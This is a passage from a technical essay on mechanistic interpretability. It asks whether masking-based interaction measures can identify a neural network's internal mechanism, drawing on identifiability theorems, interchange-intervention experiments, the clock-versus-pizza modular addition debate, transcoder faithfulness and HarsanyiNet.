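A more careful critic could accept that all these alternatives exist and doubt that training would find very different ones. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, provide some support for this. They study two-layer linear networks, which compute $W_2W_1x$ for two matrices of weights. If we replace $W_1$ with $GW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2G^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $G$, the output stays the same but the hidden activations change. (Linear networks have no interactions between variables at all, so interactions reveal nothing about this choice.)

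Braun and colleagues find that such networks can compute the same function with different representations, and different functions with similar representations. But networks that are robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom and must use task-specific representations. If ordinary training favors robust networks, two trained networks that compute the same function may be more alike internally than they have to be to compute it.

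The expectation that robust networks have few options is reasonable and could be right for many networks, but it is a hypothesis about training that researchers would need to test by examining hidden layers. Someone who uses it to infer a mechanism from interactions is relying on that hypothesis as well as on the interactions.

### Are they the same mechanism in disguise?

Some differences between networks are trivial. For example, reordering the neurons in a ReLU layer doesn't change the network's mechanism, and neither does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. A critic might suspect that B and C differ only trivially, since C looks like B with extra parts.

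Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives an example without extra parts. Here are two networks with three hidden units each:

$$\begin{aligned}
E&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-1)-6\\
F&=\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1)-10
\end{aligned}$$

Each unit in F is the mirror image of a unit in E, active where the other is inactive. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)=t$, the difference between the two networks is

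$$(x_1+x_2-2)+(-x_1-1)+(-x_2-1)-6+10=0$$

So E and F give the same output on every input, but no reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other.

For the input (2, 2) with a baseline of 0, networks E and F both have a constant of −6, no individual effects and a pair effect of 2. In E, the pair effect comes from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$, which is active only when both numbers are present. In F, it comes from $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x_1-x_2)$, which is active only when neither is present. That unit also has an effect of −2 for each number alone, which F's other two units cancel. We therefore can't infer from the pair effect that a network has a unit that detects both numbers.

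By the definition used here, in which a mechanism includes what each part computes, E and F have different mechanisms. If we set the activation of each network's first unit to 0 on the input (2, 2), E's output falls from −4 to −6 and F's doesn't change. With a coarser description that covers only where the function bends, we could call them the same, because their units switch on and off along the same lines in the input space.

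### When the whole function fixes the weights

Pairs like E and F are rare in one respect, since they depend on the incoming weights of E's three units adding up to zero, and a small change to one weight would break this. Ramakrishnan proves that, for one hidden layer of a given size, the weight settings that the function determines up to reordering and positive rescaling are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to any given setting.

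A more serious objection is that if a network's function fixes its weights up to trivial changes, and the weights fix the mechanism, then the function fixes the mechanism too. This reasoning is valid, so the objection depends on when its first premise holds. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (Albertini and Sontag, 1993) shows that it holds for a class of continuous-time networks with feedback, under what the paper calls weak genericity assumptions. Conditions of this kind exclude special coincidences among the weights.

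For networks without feedback, the early theorems assume smooth activation functions. Sussmann (1992) studied sigmoidal networks, whose neurons have an S-shaped activation function, and gave conditions under which a network with no redundant parts is unique. Vlačić and Bölcskei note in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (2019) that two of the three main earlier results apply only to networks with a single hidden layer.

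The exception is Fefferman's theorem, from *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994), which applies to tanh networks of any depth. Under generic conditions, perfect knowledge of the network's output determines the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and all the weights and thresholds, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs.

*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* lists the conditions. All thresholds and weights must be nonzero, and no two neurons in a layer may have thresholds with the same absolute value. The ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron also may not equal a fraction whose denominator is below a bound that depends on the layer's width. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range almost surely meet these conditions, but tidy hand-built networks usually don't.

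So the objection succeeds for tanh networks that meet these conditions. If two of them agree on every possible input, they have the same mechanism, so examples as strong as B and C can't occur among them. ReLU networks that agree on every input can differ in more ways, for three reasons.

First, networks with different layouts can compute the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei's example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x))$, which has two hidden layers and equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which has one. A more interesting case follows from one of their logical axioms, that "or" can be grouped in either way:

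$$\min\{1,\;x_1+\min\{1,x_2+x_3\}\}=\min\{1,\;\min\{1,x_1+x_2\}+x_3\}$$

This holds for all inputs between 0 and 1. A network built like the left side combines $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, while one built like the right side combines $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. Their interactions are identical for all inputs and baselines in that range, so you can't tell from the interactions which variables a network combines first. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that, for ReLU networks that meet a non-degeneracy condition, applying such axioms repeatedly generates every case in which two networks agree on this range.

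Second, within a fixed layout, the function doesn't always determine the weights. But *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that every layout with at least two inputs and two neurons in each hidden layer has some weight settings that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. These settings form an open set, so any small enough change to one of them gives another that is also determined.

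But Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of parameter settings where the weights can vary continuously, beyond the usual rescaling, without changing the function, even though no neuron can be removed. Because the set is open, these cases don't depend on a precise coincidence. Different weights can implement the same mechanism, so this doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. But it does mean that in these networks, one can't infer the mechanism by first recovering the weights from the function.

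Third, the positive results hold only under certain conditions. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) shows that the weights can't be determined if a network has "twin" neurons. For example, if two neurons in a single hidden layer have the same incoming weights and bias, we can move some outgoing weight from one to the other without changing the network's output. Grillo and Montúfar report that researchers have only started to classify the corresponding symmetries of transformers, the networks behind current language models. There may not yet be a theorem that covers the models in the interaction studies.

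### Why masked outputs are not enough

All of these theorems also assume that the network's output is known on a continuous range of inputs, usually every possible input. An interaction study has only $2^n$ outputs for each input it examines, and these don't always determine the function. A and B have the same masked outputs but compute different functions, so an identifiability theorem doesn't apply to the pair.

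Grillo and Montúfar prove that, for the layouts they cover, the number of independent ways a network's function can vary equals its number of weights and biases minus its number of hidden neurons. One is subtracted for each hidden neuron because the neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine weights and biases, so its function can vary in seven independent ways. Four masked outputs can fix at most four of these, which typically leaves a three-dimensional family of different functions with the same interactions.

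With ten numerical inputs, one hidden layer of $m$ neurons and one output, the count is $11m+1$, which exceeds the 1,024 masked outputs once the layer has 94 neurons. The gap is much larger for language models, because masking a word replaces its whole embedding at once. With ten words, a model with 14 billion parameters still has only 1,024 masked outputs.

Even in smaller networks, having enough interaction values doesn't guarantee that they determine the weights. Grillo and Montúfar note that the corresponding dimension is only partly understood for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, unit output weights and inputs restricted to 0 and 1. Those inputs are the masked states of an all-ones input with a baseline of 0.

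The location of the inputs matters as well as their number. One way to reconstruct a ReLU network from its outputs is to find the boundaries where its neurons switch on and off, since the function bends there. In A, these boundaries are the lines $x_1+x_2=0$ and $x_1+x_2=1$, while in B both neurons switch along $x_1=x_2$. Finding such a line requires outputs from points close together on both sides of it. The masked states of (1, 1) are the four corners of a square, so they don't show where the function bends between them.

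Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, derive conditions under which a finite sample of inputs determines a deep ReLU network locally, meaning that no nearby weights give the same outputs except through rescaling. Someone trying to recover a network's weights could look for a sample that meets those conditions. A masking study instead uses the states needed to compute interactions, and universal matching holds for those states whether or not they determine anything about the weights.

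## What measurements inside trained networks add

People designed most of the matching networks in the previous section to make a point. To find out whether training also produces networks that behave alike but compute differently, researchers have to measure what a network's parts do while it runs.

### Testing what a component carries

Interchange interventions are one of the main tools for studying a network's internal mechanism. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores their sum at a particular location in a hidden layer, and then adds the third. To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6). We then run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations at that location with those from the (4, 5, 6) run. If the location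 carries the sum of the first two numbers, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it carries only the first number, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the later layers ignore it, the output should stay at 6.

One correct prediction could be luck, so the test has to cover many pairs of inputs, or all of them if the network is small enough. Input-output interactions can't replace this test, because they are the same whichever two numbers the network adds first.

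Geiger and colleagues applied the test to two classifiers trained on logical inferences between sentences. One, based on BERT, got 88% of the test examples right and partly followed the step-by-step procedure that had generated the correct labels. The other, a recurrent network, got 46% right and showed no sign of following that procedure. This comparison doesn't tell us whether equally accurate networks differ internally, since we wouldn't expect a network that fails the task to follow the correct procedure.

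### Two systems that match at one moment

The recurrent network and feed-forward chain in *Same behavior, different mechanism* are a cleaner case because their outputs match exactly. The recurrent network has four binary units. At every step, each unit takes the other three as input and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The probability that a unit follows this rule ranges from 0.78 to 0.85 across the four units.

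Let $s_i$ be −1 if unit $i$ starts on and 1 if it starts off. The product of three such values is −1 exactly when an odd number of the units are on. Ignoring errors, units 2, 3 and 4 therefore hold $s_1s_3s_4$, $s_1s_2s_4$ and $s_1s_2s_3$ after one step. After two steps, unit 1 holds their product:

$$(s_1s_3s_4)(s_1s_2s_4)(s_1s_2s_3)=s_1^3s_2^2s_3^2s_4^2=s_1$$

So unit 1 returns to its own starting state and the other three starting states cancel. With errors, this happens 57.8% of the time. The feed-forward chain gets the same result by copying unit 1's state to unit 2 and unit 2's state to unit 3, with each copy correct 69.7% of the time. The final state is right if both copies are correct or both are wrong, which has probability $0.697^2+0.303^2\approx0.578$.

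We can compute interactions for this pair by treating the four starting states as input variables, with "off" as the baseline, and using the probability that the output unit is on as the score. If all four units start on, both systems have a constant of 0.42, an effect of 0.16 for unit 1, and no other effects. Yet the recurrent network computes several three-way combinations along the way. If we read its unit 1 after one step instead of two, the starting states of units 2, 3 and 4 have a third-order effect of 2.24. This effect disappears by the next step, so units can combine variables even when the output shows no interaction between them.

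The systems' outputs match only after exactly two steps, so reading them after one or three steps would distinguish the systems without looking inside. If the outputs can be read only after two steps, about 17 recordings of one interior unit give odds of 20 to 1, even with a sensor that is wrong in 10% of trials.

Internal recordings can also fail to distinguish mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* describes a similar network of five units in which the experimenter records only three. If a unit's fidelity is defined as twice its probability of being correct, minus 1, the recordings depend on the two unrecorded units only through the product of their fidelities. Units that are correct 90% and 70% of the time give a product of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and units that are correct 82% and 75% of the time give 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32. No recording of the other three units, however long, can distinguish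 these cases, but directly setting one of the unrecorded units can.

### Trained networks with the same accuracy

Nobody trained that pair, but the same study trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each. Each network received six bits one at a time and output, after each bit, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

To find which hidden units carried the answer, the experimenters had a network read three bits, overwrote some of its hidden units with values from a run on a different three-bit input, and then had it read three more bits. Suppose the network first reads 100, the other run uses 110, and the last three bits are 010. Without the overwriting, the network reads two 1s and should answer "even". If the overwritten units carry the answer so far, the network should answer "odd", as if it had read 110010, which has three 1s.

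The experimenters calculated the success rate of every set of hidden units over all 512 combinations of bits. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set whose success rate exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This threshold is slightly easier to pass than it sounds, because in half of the combinations the two beginnings have the same answer and overwriting nothing would work equally well. To exceed 90% overall, a set has to succeed in more than 80% of the other combinations.

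They ran a similar test on six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small. OpenAI trained one, and another project trained the other five with the same recipe but different random seeds. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Here the components were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The experimenters replaced the outputs of some heads at the last word with those from a sentence in which Mary was the repeated name, and checked whether the model now preferred "John".

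| Model | Accuracy | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

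The best pair of heads in OpenAI's model succeeds less than half of the time, while the best pair in each of the other models succeeds more than 90% of the time. But OpenAI trained its model differently, so random variation in training may not explain the difference.

The five models that differ only in seed are more alike than their head counts suggest. At the 95% threshold, seed 777 needs two heads and seed 343 needs three, but their best pairs are only five percentage points apart. One of the five models went from needing two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, with little change in accuracy. In all five models, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. So these models may well solve the task in much the same way and differ mainly in how they divide the work among heads.

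Newer models show a similar pattern on another task. Three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, and the other two models needed exactly three.

These counts come from samples of prompts, so they can also be wrong. In the GPT-2 experiments, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, checking the success rate on 100 prompts still confirmed it 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, this still happened 16% of the time. The study therefore uses a stricter statistical test, in which data collection continues until the evidence is strong enough.

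### Could interactions tell these networks apart?

Networks can be equally accurate and still give different outputs on masked inputs, so these experiments don't show that networks with different circuits have the same interactions. Whether they do depends partly on which output we use as the score.

For the recurrent networks, masking the input 111111 with a baseline of 0 produces all 64 six-bit sequences. All 30 networks answer correctly on every sequence, so if the score is 1 when the final answer is "odd" and 0 when it is "even", they have the same masked-output table. Their AND interactions are therefore identical, whether a network carries the answer in two hidden units or four.

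Interaction studies usually use log odds. A network gives the right answer whether its log odds for that answer are 3 or 8, so 30 perfectly accurate networks could have 30 different tables of log odds. Interactions might then distinguish the networks, but we would still have to find out what the differences meant. Doubling the weights and constants in a network's last layer, for example, doubles all its log odds and AND effects without changing what any hidden unit does.

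*Same behavior, different mechanism* reports accuracies and intervention results for these networks but not interactions, so it doesn't show how well interactions agree with intervention results. A direct test would compute interactions on the same sentences for the five GPT-2 models that differ only in seed, then check whether the models with the most similar interactions also have the most similar circuits. If the agreement were strong, interactions would be a useful first indication of which models to compare internally.

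### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute about whether trained networks use different algorithms concerns modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and wrap around at 59, as a clock does at 12. The networks represented the numbers as points spaced evenly around several circles, and the paper describes two ways of computing the sum from these points.

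The *clock* algorithm adds the angles of the two points. If $w$ is the angle for the number 1, which is 30° on an ordinary clock, this requires formulas such as

$$\cos(wa+wb)=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network therefore has to multiply activations, which an attention layer can do. The *pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

$$\frac{(\cos wa,\sin wa)+(\cos wb,\sin wb)}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

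The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the sum, and ReLU neurons can compute the answer from the midpoint. The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Using several circles with different spacings helps, since numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

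On a single circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary, learned attention to one with fixed attention. When they restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured how similarly each network's scores respond to small changes in the two inputs. The similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with learned attention. They concluded that the fixed-attention network uses the pizza algorithm and the learned-attention network uses the clock algorithm.

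Much of this evidence comes from real-valued scores, which are also used to compute interactions. The next table shows the results of applying the two formulas to an ordinary clock face with one circle. The score is that of the correct answer, and masked numbers are replaced with 0.

| Input and answer | Formula | Neither number kept | One number kept | Both kept | Pair effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
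| 3 + 3 = 6 | Clock | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 + 3 = 6 | Pizza | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 + 6 = 0 | Clock | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 + 6 = 0 | Pizza | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two formulas produce identical interactions for 3 + 3, so those interactions don't show which formula produced the scores. The interactions differ for 6 + 6, so someone who knew that a network used one of these formulas could identify which one by measuring its interactions on a suitable input. Without that knowledge, they would also have to consider the many other functions that could produce a pair effect of 2.

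Later work disputes the division itself. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined the two kinds of network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Instead of studying neurons one at a time, they grouped the first-layer neurons that use the same circle. They model the input to such a neuron, before its nonlinear function, as a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If the two waves have the same shift $\varphi$, then

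$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi)=\cos\varphi\,(\cos wa+\cos wb)-\sin\varphi\,(\sin wa+\sin wb)$$

Every neuron in the group is then a mixture of the same two numbers, the coordinates of the sum of the two points. This sum is twice the pizza algorithm's midpoint. If the shifts were independent, the group would need four numbers instead.

In both released networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the inputs formed a filled disc, as midpoints do. If the supposed clock network had already added the angles, it would have placed the inputs on the edge of a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two architectures use the same algorithm.

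This is good evidence against the clock account of the first layer. But networks can start from the same representation and process it differently afterwards. The differences Zhong and colleagues measured in scores and gradients also need an explanation.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a coarser description that fits both algorithms. It compares them to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which, for example, a number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders when divided by 3 and 4. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number must be 11. In the networks, a group of neurons responds strongly to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, which narrows the answer to several candidates. Other groups have different intervals, and all the groups together leave only one candidate. The paper finds this pattern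 in both pizza and clock networks, "despite their low level differences".

These researchers all had access to every weight and activation, so missing data doesn't fully explain their disagreement. Two networks can both combine partial clues but differ in how they extract each clue. Whether they have the same mechanism depends on how much detail we expect a description of the mechanism to include.

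### One small network with thousands of explanations

Several explanations can pass the same internal test, even for a single network and a fixed level of detail. Méloux and colleagues found the 85 sub-networks that compute exclusive-or on their own, then tried to interpret each neuron in them as a logic gate. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per sub-network, or 45,543 in total.

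Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both input bits are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.25 as "true", but AND if we count only those above 0.75. We can't determine which threshold is right from the activations alone, and every neuron with such a choice multiplies the number of possible interpretations.

Some of this ambiguity comes from the kind of explanation the researchers were looking for. The neuron in this example has three activation levels, and each logic gate discards one of the distinctions between them. We could avoid choosing between the gates by saying that the neuron adds the bits and halves the result. The test for sub-networks is also fairly weak, because a part that can solve the task alone isn't necessarily the part that solves it in the full network.

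The same objection applies less easily to the 159 perfect mappings found by interchange interventions, because those tests overwrite activations in the complete network. The freedom in these mappings comes from choosing which neurons represent each step of a formula and which of their activations count as "true".

Larger networks had more explanations. As the two hidden layers widened from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpreted sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted sub-network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity.

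Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working sub-networks in its last few layers. Those layers were still very small, so it is unclear how far the numbers apply to language models.

They suggest that having several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control the network. An engineer who wants to switch off a behavior may need only one reliable way to do it. But having several explanations is a problem for someone who wants to know whether the network detects that two bits are both 1, because one explanation might include that step while another doesn't. Choosing the smallest explanation wouldn't reliably solve this, for the same reason that choosing the shortest list of interactions doesn't.

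### Replacements that match the outputs but not the steps

Another way to study a network is to replace parts of it with something easier to read. A transcoder, for example, replaces one layer and learns to predict that layer's output from its input, while a penalty keeps the number of active units small. Researchers then trace the steps in the substitute and assume that the original takes similar ones.

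Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example in which this assumption fails. The original layer takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately:

$$|x_i|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

With ordinary random inputs, a transcoder recovers these two units for each number. Olah then made one input, with 1s in the first three positions and 0s elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a unit that responds to this particular input and produces all three 1s. This unit lowers the penalty because one unit is active instead of three. The transcoder's output still fits the training data, but the original layer has no unit for this combination.

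Someone reading the transcoder might wrongly conclude that the layer detects when three numbers are present together. Interactions would correctly suggest that it doesn't. If we use the repeated input with a baseline of 0 and sum the original layer's first three outputs, each of the three numbers has an effect of 1 and no larger set has any effect. So internal evidence isn't always more reliable than masked outputs, especially when it comes from a substitute for the layer. The false detector arose from a preference for few active units, which resembles the preference for few interactions that Zhang's group uses to choose between AND-OR descriptions.

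To fix this, Olah proposes comparing how the original layer and the transcoder respond to tiny changes in the input. In the original, changing the first number affects only the first output, whereas in the transcoder it also affects the second and third. Penalizing this difference during training largely removed the false unit, although some other units remained slightly distorted. Olah presents these results as preliminary and warns against placing much confidence in them.

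Replacing one layer at a time requires the substitute to match the network after every layer. Cross-layer transcoders relax this constraint by letting a unit write directly to later layers as well. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small logical network whose steps are known. The transcoder reproduced the network's behavior but turned a chain of several steps into direct, one-step connections, so a researcher relying on it would misunderstand how the network reaches its answers.

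A different approach is to divide up the network's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into pieces that, together with a small remainder, add up to the original matrices. Each piece responds to one direction in a layer's input and writes to one direction in its output. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and by the method's estimate, the model needed an average of only 205 of them at each position in a text.

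They argue that a faithful account of the mechanism must reproduce the outputs, but that this isn't enough. Their method therefore also tries to ensure that one can remove any combination of the supposedly unnecessary pieces, or parts of them, without changing the output. Removing all of them together isn't a strict enough test, because two important pieces may cancel each other out.

The stricter test distinguishes the exclusive-or networks A and B, which have the same interactions. On the input (1, 1), A's two hidden units contribute +2 and −2. Removing either one alone changes the output, so the test counts both as necessary, even though removing both leaves the output at 0. In B, both units are inactive on this input, so removing either or both has no effect.

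The decomposition of the language model only partly passes this test. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed unnecessary pieces at random, the model's average prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.84. They then used an optimizer to search for the most damaging removals. The distance between the resulting predictions and the original model's, where 0 means no change, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. A long enough search can therefore find combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces that matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete resistance to such searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable, so it remains unclear how much resistance a faithful account needs.

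### How much the internal evidence has to settle

Each of these tests can rule out some mechanisms. If the recurrent network produced the data, recording an interior unit rules out the feed-forward chain. The disc of midpoints makes it hard to argue that the first layer of the supposed clock network receives sums of angles. Other mechanisms may remain, but we often don't need to distinguish between all of them.

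Suppose we want to know whether a sentiment classifier has an internal step that combines "not" and "good". Having three accounts of the classifier that pass every test is not a problem if all three include that step and give it the expected effect on the score. If one of them produces the same effect without the step, the question is still open, even if the other two look simpler. A researcher who finds a convincing circuit for an interaction should therefore also look for an alternative that passes the same tests without combining the interacting variables, and then choose an intervention for which the two accounts predict different outputs.

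## When an interaction corresponds to hidden units, layers or components

A logit is usually a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer plus a constant. If a score has this form and a set of variables has a nonzero AND effect on it, at least one unit in that layer depends on every variable in the set.

### What a nonzero effect requires

To prove this, write $h_u(x_T)$ for the activation of unit $u$ on a masked state and $w_u$ for its outgoing weight. AND interactions are linear, so for any non-empty set $S$, the effect on the score is a weighted sum of the effects on the units' activations:

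$$v(x_T)=c+\sum_u w_u h_u(x_T)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(S)=\sum_u w_u I_{h_u}(S)$$

Suppose masking some variable $i$ in $S$ never changes a unit's activation. Each subset of $S$ that lacks $i$ can be paired with the same subset plus $i$. The unit has the same activation in both states, but the two activations enter $I_{h_u}(S)$ with opposite signs, so they cancel and $I_{h_u}(S)=0$. If each unit had at least one such variable in $S$, every term in the sum would be 0, and so would $I(S)$.

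If {take, it, easy} has an effect of 2 on the sentiment classifier's logit, some unit in the last hidden layer must depend on all three words. That unit need not be an idiom detector. For example, in exclusive-or network B, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ depends on both bits and contributes −1 to the pair effect of −2, even though it is inactive when both bits are present.

The proof also shows that at least one unit must have a nonzero effect for $S$ in its own activation. Receiving all the variables in $S$ isn't enough. For example, an activation of $x_1+x_2$ depends on both inputs, but its pair effect is 0, so it can't be the source of an interaction between them.

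How useful this result is depends on the architecture. In a fully connected network, nearly every unit in the last hidden layer receives information from every input variable, so the requirement rules out few units. Language models usually normalize the last hidden layer before computing logits, dividing each activation by a quantity computed from all of them, so a unit that had responded to only one word can then depend on all the others too. The result is more useful for networks with restricted connections, where most units can't depend on all the variables in a given set.

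### Interactions that no hidden unit computes

The result fails for log odds when there are more than two possible answers. We have already seen two words interact in the log odds of the correct answer because each favoured a different wrong answer. No hidden unit has to combine the inputs for this to happen. Suppose the three logits are 0, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with one hidden unit carrying $x_1$ and another carrying $x_2$. The log odds of the first class are

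$$v=\log\frac{1}{e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}}=-\log\left(e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}\right)$$

For the input (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, this gives:

| Inputs kept | Logits | Log odds of the first class | AND effect of that set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0, 0, 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| first | 0, 1, 0 | −1.31 | −0.62 |
| second | 0, 0, 1 | −1.31 | −0.62 |
| both | 0, 1, 1 | −1.69 | 0.24 |

The inputs first meet when the network converts its logits into probabilities, where all the answers compete.

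Such effects can be large. If the logits are 0, $Lx_1$ and $Lx_2$, the pair effect is $2\log(1+e^L)-L-2\log 2$, which is about 3.6 for $L=5$ and grows with $L$. Language models choose between tens of thousands of possible next words, so an interaction in the log odds of one word might arise because two words in the prompt favour different alternatives to it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by explaining the difference between two logits. This difference is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so the dependence result applies to it. In the three-class example, no difference between logits has a pair effect. With two classes, the log odds already equal the difference between the logits, so the problem doesn't occur.

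The sparsity rule for AND-OR interactions creates a separate exception. Suppose a network outputs $x_1+x_2$, again with each bit carried by its own unit. Its outputs on the masked states of (1, 1) are 0, 1, 1 and 2. We can describe them exactly with an effect of 1 for each bit, or with an AND effect of 1 and an OR effect of 1 between the two bits. Both descriptions have a total absolute effect of 2, so the rule permits either. The second contains two interactions between the bits even though no unit depends on both.

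The dependence result therefore covers exact AND-only effects on a logit or a difference between logits. Many of the group's experiments report fitted AND-OR effects on log odds, and for those we can't assume that any hidden unit combines the variables.

### Detecting interactions from the weights

An older method reverses the direction of inference and starts from the connections inside the network. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, reasoned that variables can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit. They looked for units in the first hidden layer that have strong connections both from several inputs and to the output. For a set $S$, the strength is

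$$\omega(S)=\sum_u z_u\,\min_{i\in S}|W_{ui}|$$

Here $W_{ui}$ is the weight from input $i$ to unit $u$, and $z_u$ measures how strongly the unit can influence the output. With one hidden layer, $z_u$ is the absolute value of the unit's outgoing weight. Because of the minimum, a unit contributes little if even one variable in the set is weakly connected to it.

Unlike masking, this method needs no baseline value, and it points to particular units. It also gives one result for the whole network instead of one for each input. For the exclusive-or networks, it gives the pair of bits a strength of 3 in network A and 2 in networks B, C and D, although the AND effect is −2 in all four.

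Although the formula provides this extra information, it can report interactions that don't exist, because it uses absolute values and so ignores cancellation. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$ equals $x_1+x_2$ everywhere, so it has no interaction between its inputs for any input or baseline, but the formula gives the pair a strength of 2, the same as for B. Tsang, Cheng and Liu trained their networks with a penalty on large weights, which should make such cancelling connections less common.

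### Building the correspondence into a network

HarsanyiNet removes the ambiguity by restricting what hidden units can do. Each unit takes its inputs from a learned selection of units in earlier layers, called its children. In the first layer, the children are input variables. The unit computes a weighted sum of its children's activations, sets the result to zero if any child is inactive, and then applies a ReLU. Its receptive field is all the input variables that reach it through its children.

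This design is what guarantees that masking any variable in a unit's receptive field turns the unit off. Variables outside the field can't affect the unit. If $R_u$ is the receptive field and $z_u(x)$ is the activation on the complete input, the activation on a masked state is therefore

$$z_u(x_T)=\begin{cases}z_u(x)&\text{if }R_u\subseteq T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Such a function has only one nonzero AND effect. The effect belongs to $R_u$ and equals $z_u(x)$. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units in all its layers, which connect to it directly, so linearity gives

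$$I(S)=\sum_{u:\,R_u=S}w_u z_u(x)$$

A HarsanyiNet could compute exclusive-or with one unit for each bit and a third unit that receives both. The third unit can have an activation of 2 on the input (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of −1, which gives the pair effect of −2. This resembles network A. Network B could not be a HarsanyiNet, because its unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ has to be active when only the first bit is present, and a HarsanyiNet turns off any unit with an absent child.

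An interaction can correspond to several units, because units with the same receptive field all contribute to it and the interaction is the sum of their contributions. In the image version, all the channels at one position have the same field, and the CIFAR-10 network has 512 channels. Two of them could contribute +3 and −3 and leave no visible interaction, but we still know exactly which units to examine.

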